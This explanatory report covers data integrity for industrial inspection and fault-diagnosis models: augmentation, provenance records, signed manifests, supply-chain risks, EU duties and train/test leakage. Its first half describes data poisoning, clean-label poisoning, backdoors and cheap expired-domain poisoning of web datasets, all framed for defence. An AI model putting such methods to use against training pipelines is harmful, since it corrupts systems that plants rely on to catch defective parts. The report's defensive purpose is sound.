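# Integrity Risks in Industrial AI Trained on Augmented Sensor and Image Data

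## What integrity means here and how an industrial model gets its training data

Manufacturers use machine learning to find defective parts on the production line and to detect when a machine is close to failure. For inspection, a camera photographs each part and a model classifies the part as good or defective. For maintenance, sensors record vibration, current or temperature, and a model compares the recording with known patterns of wear or healthy running. The model derives its rules for recognizing a scratch or a worn bearing from examples, not from rules written by people, so it will derive the wrong rules if the examples are wrong.

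The training examples that matter most are scarce. Suppose a plant makes 20,000 parts a day and 0.5% are defective. That makes 100 defects a day, but they are of different types. A type of crack that accounts for one defect in a hundred turns up about once a day, so collecting 500 pictures of it would take well over a year. Engineers therefore use augmentation, which means adding altered copies of real samples, or generated samples, to a training set. Examples include a mirrored photograph, a recording with extra noise, and a synthetic defect, which is a fault that software has drawn, pasted or generated. Augmentation increases the number of samples but not the number of physical units (the real parts, bearings or machines that the samples came from).

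### Two meanings of integrity

In computer security, integrity concerns whether data has been altered. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives the legal definition, "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", alongside narrower ones that cover only unauthorized changes. The industrial-control standard ANSI/ISA-99, quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Data Integrity* entry, also includes accidental changes. A note to that definition limits it to the constancy of the data values and excludes the information they represent. Under that reading, if an inspector records a cracked housing as good, the record keeps its integrity as long as nobody changes it afterwards, and its checksum, a short number computed from a file to reveal later changes, will still match.

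NIST has a separate vocabulary for machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. An integrity violation forces the model to fail at its intended task and produce the predictions the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information about the training data or the model. In the example plant, an attacker might cause an availability breakdown by corrupting the data so badly that the model rejects half of production and the staff switch it off. Teaching the model to pass one supplier's cracked castings would be an integrity violation, and recovering pictures of an unreleased product from it would be a privacy compromise. Data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a model learns,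 can cause either an availability breakdown or an integrity violation. Vassilev and colleagues exclude ordinary flaws such as inaccuracy, but a factory has to address those as well as attacks.

The data quality literature instead judges data by whether they suit the user's needs. Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond accuracy*, define data quality as data that are "fit for use by data consumers". They asked business school alumni to rate 118 attributes of data, and the 355 who answered rated accuracy and correctness highest. The ratings fell into twenty dimensions, some of which make sense only relative to a task. The respondents were office users of databases rather than engineers training a model, but the idea applies well to training data. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a standard on data quality for machine learning, lists balance and representativeness alongside accuracy and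 completeness. VDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Quality Management* (2026), guidance from the German car industry association, gives the example of data from the day shift only. Photographs taken only on that shift can be accurate and unaltered but still unfit for a line that also runs at night.

Integrity here means that neither the model nor its data has been wrongly altered, by accident or on purpose, and that the plant can rely on the model's outputs for their intended use. A model that sorts real parts needs both properties.

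The cause of an error makes no difference to training. A typical training algorithm looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

where x_i is a sample, y_i its label, f_θ(x_i) the model's output and ℓ a penalty for disagreement between output and label. The formula has no term for who entered y_i or why. If a scratched part carries the label "good", it pulls the parameters in the same wrong direction whether a tired inspector mistyped or an intruder edited the database. That may be why CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) put "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning" in one phrase, although most authors keep the word poisoning for the deliberate kind.

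How a plant should test its training data depends on whether errors are accidental or deliberate. Suppose tired inspectors have mislabelled 100 of 10,000 training images, roughly at random. A colleague who re-checks 300 randomly chosen images will find about three of the errors, and has only a 5% chance of finding none. An intruder may need to mislabel only ten well-chosen images, in which case the same re-check would miss all of them about 74% of the time. The intruder can also alter the samples and leave the labels unchanged, which Vassilev and colleagues call clean-label poisoning, and the colleague may then agree with every label. To guard against someone who adapts to the check, a plant also needs protected originals, access records and a search for backdoors, which are hidden rules triggered by a particular pattern in the input. These measures don't catch the tired inspectors' errors,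 because the inspectors were authorised to enter the labels.

### Supervised detectors and anomaly detectors

A supervised detector learns from labelled examples of both good and defective cases. VDA uses the shop-floor labels OK and NOK, for "not OK". Training places a boundary between the two groups, and wrong labels can put that boundary in the wrong place. Even with correct labels, a detector can miss types of fault that are absent from its training set. A detector trained on scratches and dents may pass a stain with high confidence, because its data included no stains labelled as defective.

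An anomaly detector learns only from data assumed to be normal, called the normal pool, and flags whatever differs from it. One common design is the autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. After training on normal parts, it rebuilds them well and unfamiliar parts badly, so the size of the error serves as the anomaly score. VDA considers anomaly detection particularly suitable where faults are rare and few or no pictures of faulty products exist, which is the case on many production lines.

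Anomaly detection still needs correct data. VDA groups it with unsupervised learning, which works without labels, but somebody has to decide that the training pool is normal, and that decision amounts to one label on the whole pool. If the example plant takes 10,000 parts straight off the line, about 50 of them are defective, and a manual sort that catches four in five still leaves ten. Defective or attacked samples in the normal pool are called contamination, whatever put them there. The detector may then learn to treat similar defects as normal. A pool can also be too narrow. If it contains no castings from a second supplier, whose surface is slightly duller, the detector will reject good castings from that supplier.

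A mislabelled picture in the defect archive damages a supervised detector but does not affect the training of an anomaly detector, which does not use that archive.

### From the sensor to the threshold

Consider an aluminium housing with a scratch on one face, and a conveyor motor whose bearing has begun to wear.

A camera photographs the housing at 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. An accelerometer on the motor measures vibration 25,600 times a second for ten seconds, producing 256,000 numbers. Errors can enter at this stage, before any software processes the data. VDA warns that changing light, dirt and vibration affect image quality, and that sensors age and lose calibration. A loosely mounted accelerometer can distort the high frequencies in which early bearing wear tends to show. An intruder with access to the line can also tamper with the data without altering any image file, by sticking a small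 mark on selected parts before the camera photographs them.

Both files travel over the plant network to a server. NIST's *data integrity* entry covers data in storage, during processing and in transit, and problems occur in all three. Two cameras can write files under the same part number, compression can smooth away a hairline crack, and a clock that runs a day slow can place the motor recording beside the wrong maintenance entry. Anyone with permission to write to the server can also replace files.

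The data then needs labels. An inspector looks at the photograph and enters NOK. A raw vibration trace is much harder to judge by eye, so its label often comes from the maintenance log. If a fitter replaced the motor's bearing on Thursday, an engineer marks the previous week's recordings as faulty, but can only guess whether the wear began on Monday or three weeks earlier. The motor's ground truth, VDA's term for the reference data that people consider correct, therefore rests partly on an assumption about dates. VDA counts inconsistent labelling among the typical problems with ground truth.

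Many models take inputs of a fixed and fairly small size, so software cuts the photograph into 64 patches of 250 by 250 pixels and the recording into 125 windows, each 0.08 seconds long and containing 2,048 readings. The scratch crosses three patches. If every patch inherits the label NOK (defective) from the housing, 61 of the 64 are labeled defective but show sound metal. Windows recorded without load are mislabeled in the same way if a worn bearing affects the readings only under load. Engineers must also keep all the data from one housing in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise data leakage (information shared between the two sets) makes the test scores better than real performance.

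Software then augments the data, perhaps by adding ten altered copies of each piece. It might mirror, rotate or darken patches, and stretch windows in time or mix them with noise. An alteration can make a correct label wrong, for instance by darkening a patch until the scratch disappears. Augmentation also multiplies earlier mistakes. If the inspector had entered OK by accident, three scratched patches would have the wrong label before augmentation and 33 after it.

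Training then fits the model to these pieces. Plants rarely build everything themselves. They may start from a model that another organisation has trained on general images, and run it with open-source libraries. Vassilev and colleagues include control of the model's parameters and source code among an attacker's possible capabilities, so a model can be corrupt even when every sample from the plant is correct.

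The finished model gives each part or recording a score, and an engineer chooses the threshold above which the system raises an alarm. For an anomaly detector, one simple method is to score 1,000 normal parts that were not used in training and set the threshold so that ten of them, or 1%, score above it. If those 1,000 parts came unsorted from the example plant, about five are defective and will probably be among the ten with the highest scores. Even with perfect training data, the threshold would then be too high, the real false-alarm rate would be about half the intended 1%, and defects that score just below the threshold would pass as good.

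### Counting the errors on 20,000 parts

On an average day the example plant makes 100 defective parts and 19,900 good ones. Suppose a detector catches 90 of the defective parts and wrongly rejects 199 good ones. Its miss rate, the share of defective parts that it passes as good, is 10 out of 100, or 10%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of good parts that it rejects, is 199 out of 19,900, or 1%. The table compares this detector with a model that calls every part good.

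| | Calls every part good | Working detector |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught | 0 | 90 |
| Defects missed | 100 | 10 |
| Good parts rejected | 0 | 199 |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 98.96% |
| Miss rate | 100% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 1% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.46 |

Accuracy is close to useless on a line where good parts outnumber defects by 199 to 1. The model that labels every part good is right 99.5% of the time and misses every defect. It is even more accurate than the working detector, whose few false alarms lower its accuracy more than missing every defect would.

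F1 leaves out the good parts that a model correctly passes. With TP for defects caught, FP for good parts rejected and FN for defects missed, the formula is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The working detector's F1 is 180/389, or 0.46. It is low because only 90 of the 289 rejected parts (31%) are defective. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much it costs to reinspect a rejected part compared with sending a customer a cracked one, and F1 doesn't measure either cost.

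AUROC is calculated from the model's scores and doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of defects caught against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It also equals the probability that a randomly chosen defective part scores higher than a randomly chosen good part, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a model that gives every part the same score gets 0.5.

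Two models with the same high AUROC can behave very differently. The plant's daily output contains 100 × 19,900 = 1,990,000 pairs of one defective and one good part, and an AUROC of 0.99 means that the good part scores higher in 19,900 of them. One model might score 99 defects above every good part and the remaining defect below them all, so a suitable threshold would catch 99 defects without a false alarm. Another might score 199 good parts above all the defects, so the plant would have to reject those 199 good parts before it caught any defects.

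F1 has a different weakness. It depends on the mix of good and defective parts, which matters when engineers have added extra defects to a test set. On a balanced test set of 1,000 good and 1,000 defective parts, the working detector, with the same 10% miss rate and 1% false-alarm rate, would catch 900 defects, miss 100 and reject ten good parts, giving an F1 of 0.94. On the line, the same detector has an F1 of 0.46 and rejects more than two good parts for every defect it catches.

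## Recording and protecting the origin of every sample

Suppose an engineer learns in June that camera 2's lens was dirty for the first week of March. Before training another model, the plant has to find every photograph the camera took that week and every altered copy. File names and folder dates are unreliable because software has since cut, mirrored and renamed the files. The plant needs to keep a record of every sample from the moment it is created.

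The record for an original sample gives the physical unit, the machine, the time, the sensor settings and the person who assigned the label. The record for an augmented sample also needs its parent (the sample that software altered to make it), the transformation, the parameters, the software version and the random seed (the starting number for the program's random choices). With these details, an engineer can usually recreate the augmented sample exactly. The table shows two filled-in records for the example plant.

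| Field | Image patch | Vibration window |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | HSG-0418823-r3c5-a02 | MTR07-0310-w037-a01 |
| Physical unit | Housing 0418823 | Bearing B-2291 |
| Machine | Inspection station A | Conveyor motor 7 |
| Time of recording | 3 March 2026, 02:14:07 UTC | 10 March 2026, 09:30:00 UTC |
| Sensor settings | Camera 2, exposure 4 ms, lamp at 80% | Accelerometer 11, 25,600 readings a second, motor under load |
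| Position in the original | Row 3, column 5 of the 64 patches | Readings 73,729 to 75,776 of 256,000 |
| Label | NOK, scratch | Faulty, inferred from bearing replacement on 12 March |
| Labelled by | Inspector 14, 3 March 2026 | Engineer 6, 16 March 2026 |
| Parent | HSG-0418823-r3c5 | MTR07-0310-w037 |
| Transformation | Mirror left to right, then darken | Add Gaussian noise |
| Parameters | Brightness × 0.82 | Standard deviation 0.02 g |
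| Random seed | 40127 | 88213 |
| Software | Augmentation script 3.2, image library 1.4.0 | Augmentation script 3.2, numerical library 2.1.0 |
| Hash of the file (shortened) | 9f2c…71ab | 04de…c38f |

The physical unit of the vibration window is the bearing, not the motor. A fitter replaced motor 7's bearing on 12 March, so later recordings from that motor belong to a different unit, even though the accelerometer stayed in place. Engineers need the physical unit field again when they split the data into training and test sets.

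Software has to write these records, because 10,000 photographs, each cut into 64 patches with ten altered copies per patch, give 7.04 million samples. It makes sense to store each label once, with the original patch, and have the software look it up for the copies through the parent field. If an inspector passes a housing by mistake and its scratch spans three patches, correcting those three labels also corrects the labels of the patches' 30 copies.

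*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends storing each permanently altered sample, such as a cropped or flipped image, as a new entry with its changes documented. This does not cover the temporary images that many training programs create in memory and discard after use, which leave no file to record. For these, the plant should keep the settings, seed and software version of the whole training run.

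### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a fixed-length value computed from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single pixel in an image gives a very different value. An intruder can often construct a different file with the same ordinary checksum, but cryptographic hashes are designed to make this infeasible.

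A plant can protect a data set with hashes and signatures in five steps:

1. As soon as the camera or sensor writes a file, a program computes its hash.
2. The program also hashes the record, because the label is stored there. Otherwise someone could change NOK to OK while the hash of the photograph still matched.
3. The program puts all the hashes in one list, called a manifest, and hashes the manifest. This single value changes if anyone alters, adds or removes a sample.
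4. The person or device responsible for the data signs that value with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make a new one.
5. Before each training run, a program recomputes every hash and checks the signature.

Without the signature, the hashes would stop few intruders, because someone who can replace a photograph on the server can probably also replace the manifest with one whose hashes match. The private key should therefore be kept off the server, ideally in a device that never releases it.

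Because an old manifest keeps its valid signature, an intruder could restore last year's data set, including label errors that staff have since corrected, and it would pass the check in step 5. NSA recommends tracking changes in an append-only ledger, where staff can add entries but not remove them. If every entry contains the hash of the one before it, altering an old entry breaks the chain. The plant can then compare the manifest with the newest entry, provided it keeps a copy of that entry's hash elsewhere.

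NSA also wants anyone who revises the data to sign the revision, using quantum-resistant signature standards. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the plant should abort the run and audit the whole database. NSA accepts that organisations may need to delete old material, which is difficult in an append-only system. One solution is to delete the file but keep its record and hash.

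A hash proves only that a file has not changed since it was hashed, not that the file was right to begin with. A photograph blurred by a dirty lens will still match its hash. A signature also identifies who entered a label, but the label can still be wrong, and an intruder who has stolen an inspector's login and key can sign false labels that pass every check. Content Credentials are signed metadata that record where a media file came from and how people edited it. The NSA warns that this metadata alone cannot establish whether the content is "true".

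If the server first hashes a photograph only after compressing it, the hash cannot reveal errors or tampering that occurred in the camera, on the network or during compression.

### Weak points in the supply of data and software

Many sensor readings reach the training set through a historian, a database that stores a plant's time-stamped process values, often for years. To save space, a historian may store a new reading only when it differs from the last stored one by more than a set amount, and fill the gaps by interpolation on export. With a threshold of 0.5 °C, a bearing temperature that varies between 61.0 and 61.4 °C can be exported as a flat line. A model trained on such exports may later treat ordinary live readings as unusual. Exports can also drop the flags that mark a faulty sensor, or contain the same hour twice when the clocks go back. Hashing the export file does not detect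 any of these problems. The record should include the query, time zone and interpolation setting. Raw vibration recordings are better kept outside the historian.

Labelling contractors need to see the pictures but have no reason to send them back. If the plant accepts only labels, each tied to the hash of a picture, a contractor cannot alter the plant's pictures by accident or on purpose. The plant should also ask for a code identifying who made each label, since one person who misunderstood the definition of a dent may account for most of the errors in a batch.

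Machine vendors are harder to control. Their inspection stations often run closed software that sharpens or compresses each picture before saving it, and a remote update can change that processing. Unless the record includes the firmware version, engineers may mistake a change in the processing for a change in the parts.

The best figures on tampering concern downloaded datasets. Some very large image collections are lists of web links, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change the content it delivers. NSA estimates that effective poisoning this way costs roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for the COYO-700M collection. Curators can counter this by publishing a hash for each item, so users can discard items that don't match. A plant is more likely to download a single archive of bearing recordings from a university, so those costs don't apply directly. But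 a hash on the same web page as the archive gives little protection, because an intruder who replaced one could replace the other.

Web-scale collections can still affect a factory through pretrained models. NSA recommends asking providers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. This is a modest assurance, because a provider may well not know about successful poisoning. Hashing the model file shows only that the plant has the version the provider published. Some model file formats can also run code when opened, so staff should prefer formats that hold only numbers.

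Augmentation libraries can also carry attacks, and even an ordinary update can change the augmented data. A new version might fill the empty corners of a rotated patch with black instead of mirrored metal. The plant should therefore pin the library version and check the package's hash. It can also recreate a random selection of augmented copies from their parent samples and compare their hashes with those of the stored copies. A compromised library would reproduce its own tampering, so an independent program is better for this check, at least for simple operations such as mirroring.

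### The joint guidance of May 2025

The NSA and its partners wrote *AI Data Security* mainly for defence contractors, government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its advice is voluntary and covers AI in general, and some of it needs adapting for a factory. The agencies divide the risks into three groups: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift.

Organisations should examine data before accepting it, sign it on arrival, track its origin and seek certification from suppliers. They must then protect it against insiders as well as outside intruders.

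To counter maliciously modified data, NSA recommends running anomaly detection before training to remove suspicious samples, and cleaning the data again before every later training run. In the example plant, however, a type of crack that occurs once in 20,000 parts is a statistical outlier, so an automatic filter may delete the pictures that a supervised detector most needs. A person should check the samples the filter selects before anyone deletes them.

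NSA also suggests adding harmless data, including augmented samples, until they "outnumber" the poisoned ones. This works only if the plant knows which samples are harmless. If ten of 10,000 images are poisoned and software makes ten augmented copies of every image, the result is 110 poisoned images among 110,000, which is still 0.1%. To lower the poisoned share, the plant would have to augment only samples it has good reason to trust.

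In the same group of recommendations, NSA advises organisations to check metadata for completeness and consistency before training, and to find unintended duplicates, including near-duplicates. Both checks depend directly on good sample records. Engineers create near-duplicates on purpose when they augment data, and the parent field lets them separate these from accidental copies.

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives or in what those data mean. NSA recommends monitoring inputs and outputs, comparing their statistics with those of the training data, and retraining regularly. It also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This rule is weak in a factory, where a failed lamp or a new supplier can change every picture within a minute, and an attacker can work slowly. Even NSA's first example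 of drift, a change of units from miles to kilometres, is abrupt. Sample records are more useful because engineers can use them to check whether the change began when somebody replaced a lamp or when an unknown user logged in.

### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets data requirements for systems classified as high-risk, which face the Act's strictest duties. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers need suitable practices for collecting data, documenting its origin, labelling and cleaning it, and dealing with gaps. Data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The Commission's summary on the same page omits that qualification but has no legal force.

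Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. A system that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them.

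Most systems that sort good parts from bad probably fall outside these articles. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026, narrowed the term "safety component", on which much of the high-risk classification depends. A system does not perform a safety function if it serves only purposes such as performance optimisation or quality control unrelated to safety. A component described as "quality control" can still qualify as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property.

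The amendment also removed machinery from the direct scope of Articles 10 and 15. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230). The systems concerned include anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people near a machine, according to the French workplace-safety body EUROGIP.

| Industrial system | Duties on data and records | Date |
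|---|---|---|
| Quality inspection with no bearing on safety | No high-risk duties | None |
| Safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk safety component in a lift or pressure equipment | AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety-critical software and data in machinery | Machinery Regulation, protection and logging | 20 January 2027 |
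| High-risk AI safety component in machinery | Further requirements modelled on the AI Act | By 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant AI Act date generally come under its duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation deals mainly with the finished machine. Manufacturers must identify software and data critical for meeting the safety requirements and protect them against "accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software, and its control system must allow a log of interventions and safety-software versions to be kept for five years after each upload. For self-evolving systems with some autonomy, data on safety-related decisions must remain available for one year. The protection rule seems to cover the parameters of a trained safety model, but it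 is less clear that it covers the original training images.

CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (January 2026) asked the Commission to postpone the rules on corruption and the five-year log because the relevant technical standards were not due until late 2026. The July amendment did not postpone them. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, the date that EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency, also gives. Some older documents give 14 January, which was the date before a correction.

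## Splitting the data so that one part never appears on both sides

Before training, engineers set aside some of the data to test the finished model. The test score predicts performance on the line only if the test parts are new to the model. Splitting software usually assigns files at random, one at a time, so two photographs of the same housing can land on opposite sides of the split. A model that has learned to connect that housing with the label NOK will get the second photograph right even if it has learned nothing about scratches. This is data leakage, and engineers can prevent most of it by splitting on the physical unit field in the sample records.

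### How leakage arises

The most direct way to cause leakage is to augment first and split afterwards. Suppose the example plant photographs 200 parts, makes ten altered copies of each photograph and splits the 2,000 copies at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. Each copy has nine siblings made from the same part. A test copy shows an unfamiliar part only if all nine siblings are in the test set too, and the probability of that is about

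0.2⁹ = 0.000000512,

or roughly one in two million. For the test set to contain an unfamiliar part, all ten copies of that part must land there. The chance that this happens to even one of the 200 parts is about 200 × 0.2¹⁰, or one in 50,000. Real data sets give similar figures. In *Toward an Optimal Configuration for Tree Species Classification from Bark Images* (2026), a random split left 99.9% to 100% of the test images showing a tree that also appeared in training.

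*How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (Lones, 2021) gives another reason to keep altered copies out of the test set. A model can adapt to the alterations themselves, such as artificial noise, and a test set with the same alterations will not reveal this.

Some augmentation methods blend two samples. SMOTE, a common method for tables of readings, creates a new fault sample at a point between two real ones. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites experiments on medical and credit-card data in which applying SMOTE before the split put close neighbours on both sides and inflated the accuracy. If the two real samples behind a blended one end up on different sides, the blended sample should be left out of both.

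Cutting a recording into windows has the same effect as copying a photograph. The ten-second recording of the conveyor motor gives 125 windows, and a random split puts about 25 of them in the test set. About 96% of those test windows have an immediate neighbour in the training set, recorded less than a tenth of a second earlier or later. If the windows overlap, some of the same readings appear in both sets.

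Engineers who know about this problem often keep each recording whole and split the data by load or speed, for example by training on recordings made at low motor load and testing on those made at high load. This still leaks if the same bearings ran at every load, because the model can recognise a bearing by its individual vibration pattern. The split does test whether the model copes with changing loads, which the plant needs. But the plant also needs the model to diagnose bearings installed later, since it already knows whether those in the training set are faulty. A test with new bearings at a new load would cover both needs. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines leakage relative to the predictions the model will have to make in use.

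Scaling can leak test data more subtly. Software usually rescales each sensor channel to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and if it calculates these values from the whole data set, the test data influence the training data. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured the effect of several such mistakes in 600 paired comparisons on eight small data sets. Whole-set scaling changed AUROC by only −0.01 percentage points on average. Copying a fifth of the test samples into the training set added 1.5 points, and using test labels to choose the input variables added 1.9. These averages probably understate the danger, since four of the data sets were so easy that a test without leakage already gave an AUROC above 0.98. Sharma also used random splits with no drift. If a sensor drifts, a mean taken over the whole year contains information about months that the model is supposed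 to predict. Engineers should always calculate the scaling from the training data alone, since this takes no extra work, but a suspiciously high score is more likely to come from having the same parts in both the training and test data.

### The bearing experiments

*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence on shared parts. It begins with simulated data, for which the best possible score can be calculated. The simulation has 48 bearings, half of them faulty, with 40 samples each. Each sample contains 51 numbers. Three indicate a fault and average 1.5 for faulty bearings and 0 for healthy ones. The other 48 are identity features, one per bearing, each with a base value of 8 for its own bearing. All the numbers include random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A bearing's identity is therefore much easier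 to detect than a fault, but it is useless for judging any other bearing.

The best rule for a new bearing averages the three fault features and reports a fault if the result is above 0.75. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√3, or 0.577, so the threshold lies 1.30 standard deviations from the centre of each group. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the highest possible accuracy is

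Φ(1.5 × √3 / 2) = Φ(1.30) = 90.3%.

When the test samples came from the training bearings, logistic regression and a small decision tree both scored above this ceiling, which is possible only by memorising bearings. Logistic regression also looked like the better model, but on new bearings the decision tree was better once training included four or more bearings, so a plant relying on the leaky test would have picked the wrong model.

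Earlier studies with real recordings had also found large drops in accuracy. Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024), in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*, cite one in which accuracy fell from 95% with a split by load to 53% with a split by damage size, which ensured that no damaged bearing appeared in both the training and test data. A reasonable objection to such comparisons is that a stricter split holds whole bearings back from training, and having fewer bearings to learn from could by itself lower the model's score.

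Vieira and colleagues answered it by training each model once and changing only the test set. They used recordings from the University of Ottawa, Paderborn University and Case Western Reserve University (CWRU), whose data are the field's most widely used benchmark. The table gives the results for a neural network that received the frequency spectrum of each window. The measure is macro AUROC, the average of the AUROC values for the different fault types. Guessing would score 50%.

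| Data set | Bearings absent from training | Training bearings in a new condition | Later part of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 90.21% | 94.15% | 100.00% |
| Paderborn | 61.25% | 92.27% | 100.00% |
| CWRU | 64.34% | 99.96% | 100.00% |

Each CWRU model was trained on only three recordings, one for each type of damage, all made at the same load. The models scored 99.96% on the same three bearings at other loads, but 64.34% on other bearings. Both scores come from the same trained models, so a shortage of training bearings cannot explain the difference.

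Memorised bearings may not account for all of the 36-point gap. In the CWRU data, every new bearing also had a different size of damage, which made the clean test harder. The Paderborn comparison is better evidence because Vieira and colleagues used naturally worn bearings, chose the test bearings at random, and still found a gap of 31 points.

The gap at Ottawa was only four points, partly because only the severely damaged samples in the leaky test came from training bearings. It probably also helped that the laboratory had recorded every bearing both healthy and damaged, so recognising a bearing did not reveal its label. A plant can do the same by keeping recordings from a bearing's healthy months as well as its last weeks.

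Leakage also hides differences between methods. With a clean split and 12 damaged CWRU bearings in training, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) using hand-designed measurements reached 85.06%, while the best version of the network reached 74.51%. An engineer whose network scored 99.96% on a leaky split would have had little reason to try the simpler method.

Vieira and colleagues also checked how 18 bearing papers from 2025 split their data. Eight split it at random, nine split it by operating condition, usually load, and one did not explain its split. All 18 reported scores above 94%, and five reported 100%. The sample is small, and only ten of the papers were chosen at random, but an earlier review they cite found rigorous splits in just six of 55 papers.

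Even a benchmark designed to prevent leakage can allow some. In *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik keep each recording on one side of the train/test split. On the CWRU data, they obtained a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the classes) of 1.000 when only the load changed between training and testing, and 0.512 when the damaged bearings in the test set were absent from training. On unseen Paderborn bearings, their best model reached 0.355. They take the perfect score as a sign that a change of load is a mild challenge, but memorisation seems likelier because the same damaged bearings were on both sides.

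The objection about having fewer bearings has some merit. Vieira and colleagues varied the number of Ottawa training bearings from one to four per fault type while keeping the total number of samples processed in training about the same, and the score rose with the number of bearings. This limits what augmentation can achieve, because altered recordings of one bearing, however many, are a poor substitute for recordings of a second bearing.

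Cross-validation makes better use of scarce units than a single split. Engineers divide the units into, say, five groups and train five models, each tested on the group left out of its training, so every unit is used for testing once. The plant can then train its final model on all the units, and the cross-validated score will usually slightly underestimate that model's performance. Repeating the split with different groupings also shows how much the score depends on which units are used for testing. The clean Paderborn score had a standard deviation of 18 points over 20 splits, so the score from a single split would have been unreliable.

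### The order of work

1. Decide what has to be new in the test. This is usually the part or bearing, but it should be the whole machine if the model will run on machines that supplied no training data.
2. Put everything that comes from one unit into one group, including recordings at different loads and photographs from different days.
3. Divide the groups into a training set, a validation set for choosing the model and threshold, and a test set. Each set should contain several units of every fault type, if there are enough.
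4. Cut the recordings into windows and the photographs into patches.
5. Use only the training set to calculate scaling values, fill gaps and select input variables, then apply the results to the other sets.
6. Augment the training set only. An image generator that makes synthetic defects must also learn from training parts alone.
7. Have a program compare the unit numbers in the three sets and stop the training run if any number appears twice.

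Leaving validation aside, 160 of the 200 parts in the example go into training with their 1,600 altered copies, and the other 40 form a test set of unaltered photographs. Taking ten photographs of each test part would give 400 pictures but still only 40 independent tests. If all 40 parts are defective and the model catches every one, the true miss rate could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. Counting the 400 pictures as separate tests would wrongly lower that limit to below 1%.

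Operators at many plants know which sensor made a recording but not which bearing was next to it. Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting by sensor in that case. Because a sensor also picks up vibration from neighbouring bearings, it is safer to keep all recordings from a group of nearby sensors, or from an entire machine, on the same side of the split.

Engineers can also test a finished split for leakage. *Model validation in machine learning* lists near-perfect matches between training and test samples as a warning sign, along with models that beat chance on random labels. To adapt the random-label test to physical units, engineers can give each bearing one random label for all its recordings and train a model on these labels. With a clean split, the AUROC should average about 0.5 over several repeats. If it is much higher, the model is recognising bearings that appear on both sides.

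### Photographs, coils and process data

Patches from one photograph must stay on the same side of the split. The scratch on the example housing crosses three patches, and a random split would often put one piece of the scratch in the training set and another in the test set. *ISP-AD* (2025), which describes a data set from industrial silk-screen printing, warns that the same defect may appear at different positions in several patches.

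Different photographs of one object cause the same problem when they fall on both sides of the split. In *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026) took 4,160 photographs of 172 pieces of waste. A random split put 155 of the 172 objects in both the training and test sets. It overstated the accuracy of networks trained from scratch by 15 to 19 percentage points, though part of that gap may come from differences between the training sets, since Jahan and colleagues trained separate models for each kind of split. The best network pretrained on general images still reached a macro-F1 of 98.8% on unseen objects, so a high score does not by itself prove leakage. None of the 30 earlier waste studies they reviewed had split by object.

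Leakage can also have almost no effect on the score. In *E-Waste-Bench*, Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) examined nine public collections of electronic-waste photographs and found that 42% of the images were exact or augmented copies of others in the same collection. For their own, much larger data set, they kept the test images fixed and added near-duplicates to the training set, so that 37% of the test images had a close match there. Accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points when human annotators had labelled the test images, but by 3.0 points when a model had. Duplicates tended to share the same labelling mistakes, so a model that memorised a wrong label in training could be marked correct for repeating it on the matching test image.

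The same thing can happen in a factory without automatic labelling. If an inspector accidentally passes a scratched housing, a leaky test counts the model as correct when it repeats that mistake on the housing's other patches and copies.

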